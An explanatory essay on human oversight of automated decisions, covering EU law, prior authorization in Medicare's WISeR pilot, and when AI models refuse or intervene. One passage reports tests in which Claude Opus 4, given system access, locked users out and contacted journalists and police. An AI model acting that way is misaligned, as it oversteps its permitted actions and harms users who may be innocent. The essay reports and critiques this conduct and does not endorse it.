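Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include many systems that help decide on jobs, credit and public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the competence, training and authority to do this.

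The law requires that a person be able to reverse an AI system's output, but it mostly doesn't require anyone to approve each output before it takes effect. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

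These duties have not started yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Regulators and courts will therefore not settle what counts as effective oversight for some time.

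Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

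Human intervention under the GDPR costs an organisation less than reviewing every case, because staff review only the disputed ones. But it protects only people who know a machine made the decision and have the time and confidence to object.

The word "solely" also leaves a gap, since an organisation might escape the rule by having an employee click "confirm". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The EDPS similarly recommends that organisations treat a system as though it were deciding alone if their staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

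### Can human oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. He argues that most research contradicts their main assumption, that people can reliably carry out the required oversight. He adds that the policies can do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that would not let an inaccurate algorithm decide alone may adopt it once a person has the final say. When the algorithm errs, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

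Suppose officials working alone get 5% of decisions wrong, and an agency is considering an algorithm that gets 10% wrong. The agency expects reviewers to catch 80% of the algorithm's errors, which would leave only 2% of decisions wrong. If they catch only 20%, 8% of decisions will be wrong. The reviewers still reduce the algorithm's errors, but the agency would have done better to let officials keep deciding alone, and it switched only because it trusted the reviewers to catch more.

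Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test than his claim about reviewers, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without a promise of human oversight. But his remedy makes sense even if that promise influences only some agencies. He proposes that an agency justify both the algorithm and the oversight in writing, with evidence that the oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the system. People would still need a way to correct individual decisions, and a public body could still approve a bad system.

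The EDPS is more optimistic about individual oversight but sets four conditions for it, taken from Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, the information to judge a decision, and real authority to override it. They also need "fitting intentions", meaning they try to protect the people affected.

Poland's public employment service had trouble with the first three. From 2014 to 2019, it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the algorithm's results, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and the results were hard to assess. Some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

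Human review failed in Australia's Robodebt scheme because staff had little incentive to do it carefully. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared tax and welfare records and sent people notices of supposed debts. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but their targets rewarded the number sent, and many went out without a proper review. The EDPS also describes an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that was not. They tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Better information or a clearer override button would not fix this, because a skilled reviewer may use both to pursue the employer's aims.

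### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a person who had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such people, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming them protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, whose crew had to take over suddenly when the automation stopped working. In a passage the EDPS quotes, she writes that jumping into an emergency at the last minute "is something humans do not do well".

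The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder case. One of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. According to the EDPS, US investigators found that the driver's distraction kept her from acting in time, but also that Uber had not done enough to ensure that she was supervising the car. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

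The driver was partly to blame, since her job was to watch the road. But Uber had designed that job, and people predictably stop paying attention when they supervise a machine that rarely needs intervention. If only the driver faces punishment, the company has less reason to design the job better. A developer who approves one dangerous command after dozens of harmless ones is in a similar position to the driver.

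People can also take the blame for a limit set by a machine. When an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, the doctor has to explain the delay to a patient in pain.

### When an insurer holds the veto

Under "prior authorization", an insurer will pay for certain treatments only if the doctor gets its approval first. Patients can benefit when the insurer refuses a risky and useless procedure, and other customers may pay lower premiums. But the limit mainly serves the insurer, which saves money whether or not a refusal is correct.

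KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of US commercial insurers said they used AI tools. The insurers have consistently said they do not use AI to deny prior authorization requests, but some face lawsuits alleging they used it to deny claims improperly, according to Healthcare Dive.

Typically, the doctor's staff upload medical records, and software compares them with the insurer's criteria. If the records clearly meet the criteria, the software can approve the request at once. Otherwise a clinician decides, so formally only a person can refuse a request. This arrangement is reasonable if wrong refusals are the main worry and the clinician really makes the decision.

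Several states now prevent AI alone from refusing care as medically unnecessary. California's law, in force since 2025, allows only a physician or another competent licensed professional to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. According to Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, Washington, Texas and Arizona also have such laws.

But a clinician can comply with such a rule by accepting the software's recommendation after barely reading it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said its system was simple sorting software, not AI. The software applied a fixed-rule limit, comparing diagnoses with a list of procedures, to claims for treatment patients had already received. A law about AI might not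 have covered this software, although the problem of signing without reading was the same.

### What Medicare's experiment has found

The US government is testing AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare, its insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Doctors rarely needed prior approval under the programme before January 2026, but in six states they now need it for 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or waste, such as steroid injections for back pain. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), is due to run until the end of 2031.

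Private technology companies review the requests. According to the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, a clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a reviewer. They can also treat the patient without submitting a request, in which case the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Formally, the company can stop only the payment, but that amounts to a hard block for a patient who cannot afford the treatment.

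The companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, contrasts this with Medicare's usual contractors, whose pay depends on what their reviews cost. CMS says it audits the companies, reduces their pay for inaccurate decisions and pays nothing for a refusal overturned on appeal. It can also remove a company that makes too many mistakes.

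The penalties may be too small. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that obtained CMS records through a lawsuit, found that low quality scores cut a company's pay by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a company correctly refuses 1,000 requests for equally expensive treatments and wrongly refuses another 200. If appeals overturn 20 of the wrong refusals, the company is paid for 1,180. A 10% penalty reduces this to the equivalent of 1,062, still more than the 1,000 it would have been paid for if it had made no mistakes. Only the threat of removal or the cost of handling resubmissions would then give it a financial reason to be accurate.

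Appeals are also a poor way to catch wrong refusals. DLA Piper (2026) explains that a doctor can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim. If the patient goes without treatment, there is no claim to appeal, and the company keeps its share of the savings. The penalty is therefore least likely to apply to the refusals that harm patients most.

The first study of the pilot's effects appeared in October 2026. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the six months after. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which suggests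 that prior authorization caused the drop.

The reduction in steroid injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned how to get needed treatment approved, or how to describe unneeded treatment to meet the criteria. The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was needed. A fall in use, like an agreement rate, combines errors the checker caught with good actions it blocked.

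Other evidence suggests that many early delays and refusals were unjustified. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* also describes a letter to Virtix, the Washington contractor, questioning its pattern of denials. EFF reports that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. The contractors that replied to CMS mostly blamed a rushed start. The letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

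A radiologist in Oklahoma told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the stated reason for the refusal was numbness. Some doctors suspect that AI invented details like this. The head of Oklahoma's contractor said he had not heard of any such cases. Outsiders can't tell whether the software or the clinician made the mistake, but a clinician who had read the file carefully should have caught it either way.

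Clinicians seem to change many outcomes. According to a lawsuit described by Healthcare Dive, reviewers in Texas initially approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review. So of every 100 requests, people approved 22 of the 38 that had not gone through at first. They may have been correcting the software, or the software may have worked as intended by passing unclear cases to them. In either case, we don't know how many of the remaining 16 refusals were right.

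The public review that Green recommends might have caught some of the problems before the launch. EFF reports that about a month before the launch, Ohio's contractor warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that the contractor would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. In May, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the plan to Congress before it took effect, because the plan "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. A temporary spending law that kept the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026, giving opponents another chance to end the pilot.

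### When an AI refuses an instruction

When an AI model refuses an instruction, how much it limits the user depends on the user's alternatives. If a chatbot will not write an insulting letter, the user can write it alone. If an AI controls a company's only payment system, its refusal to send money blocks the payment entirely. An AI could also go beyond refusing and try to stop the user from acting another way, for example by locking their account or calling the police.

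In some tests of its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025, Anthropic gave the model access to computer systems, told it to act boldly and showed it evidence of serious wrongdoing by users. The model often locked the users out or emailed journalists and law enforcement.

Developers' published rules mostly allow refusal but discourage this kind of intervention. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 lets it act as a conscientious objector, meaning it may openly decline to help but should not deceive or sabotage people. For now, Claude should also practically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. The absolute prohibitions likewise restrict only Claude's own actions, so it must never help make a biological weapon but is not required to prevent other people from making one. A late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells models not to enforce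 law or morality, for example through whistleblowing or vigilantism.

The distinction makes sense because an AI often sees only part of a situation. A file that looks like evidence of fraud may be a training exercise. If the AI wrongly refuses to process it, the user loses some help, but if it wrongly calls the police, an innocent person may face an investigation. A model that wrongly suspected one user in 1,000, and reported everyone it suspected, would report 1,000 innocent people for every million users. Developers' rules also distinguish refusing a task from resisting correction or shutdown.

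An AI can restrain abuses of power by refusing to help with them, even if it doesn't intervene. Anthropic notes in its constitution that people seizing power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, and it asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands". O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan make the same point about soldiers who would refuse an unlawful order.

Replacing people with AI could weaken this protection even if the AI is as likely to refuse as a person. Suppose an order requires 100 officials, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 99.4%, and that person may alert others. If 100 copies of one model do the work and all respond alike, the chance of any refusal is only 5%. This uniformity would also make a reliable refusal very powerful, because every copy would refuse.

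The main objection is that this power belongs to whoever trains the model. A company can decide what hundreds of millions of people may get help with, although none of them voted for it. It may refuse lawful requests that it finds distasteful or commercially awkward, and it could secretly exempt itself from its own limits. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But Anthropic wrote that rule, can change it, and trains the model that has to apply it.

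Competition partly protects users from a company's bad rules, because a user who thinks one model is too strict can try another. But someone planning a coup can also switch models. Refusals can restrain powerful people only if they cannot easily find another capable model that will obey, and in that case ordinary users cannot easily escape a company's bad rules either.

Basing refusals on law, as O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose, would give legislators more of this power and companies less. That is an improvement where the public can vote legislators out and courts are independent, but it offers little protection against a government that has already rewritten the law to suit itself. Companies have a stronger case for setting their own absolute limits on a few extreme harms, such as helping to make biological weapons, than on disputed moral questions, because almost nobody has a legitimate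 reason to want an exception to the limits on extreme harms.

### What makes a limit contestable

A limit is contestable if the people it affects can find out why it stopped them and get a wrong decision or a bad rule changed. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a right to override must work in practice as well as on paper. The same is true of a right to appeal.

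A limit needs a named owner with the authority to change it. In WISeR, CMS sets the rules, a technology company applies them, and another contractor formally denies the claim. If a refusal mentions a symptom the patient never had, the doctor needs to know which of them can correct it. The owner should also answer for the results, so that the clinician who signed the refusal is not the only one blamed.

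The conditions should be public. Medicare's coverage criteria are public, but EFF had to sue to obtain the companies' contracts and the guide to their audits. Little is known about how the companies' AI works. The owner of a fixed rule can publish the rule. For a learned checker, the owner should publish the standard it is meant to apply and its error rates on cases with known answers. Each refusal should come with a specific reason that the person can dispute.

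Logs should include overrides, refusals and abandoned requests. InsuranceNewsNet's *AI is coming to Medicare claims* reports that insurers covered by a CMS rule had to start publishing figures on prior authorization by the end of March 2026, and that the share of refusals overturned is almost twice as high at some insurers as at others. These figures are useful but easy to misread, because they miss wrongful refusals that nobody appeals. If an insurer wrongly refuses 30 requests and only three patients appeal, it can report three overturned refusals while the other 27 mistakes go uncounted. To estimate the true number of wrongful refusals, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of all refusals.

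People should be able to appeal before the harm occurs, and whoever decides the appeal should not gain from a refusal. What happens during the appeal also matters, because in the agenda-setter model, whoever prefers the fallback has the stronger position. If a patient goes untreated during an appeal, the insurer can win by being slow. For urgent care with a low risk of harm, the insurer could be required to pay until someone decides the appeal.

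Appeals correct single cases, so there must also be a way to amend the rule. If many people win appeals on the same ground, the owner should have to review the condition that stopped them. CMS plans one useful kind of amendment, "gold carding", which would exempt doctors from most reviews for a set period if their requests consistently meet the criteria.

If a company publishes the exact threshold for a fraud check, a dishonest clinic can stay just below it. The company could instead share such thresholds confidentially with an independent auditor. Anyone refused because of one would still need to be told why and be able to appeal to someone outside the company.
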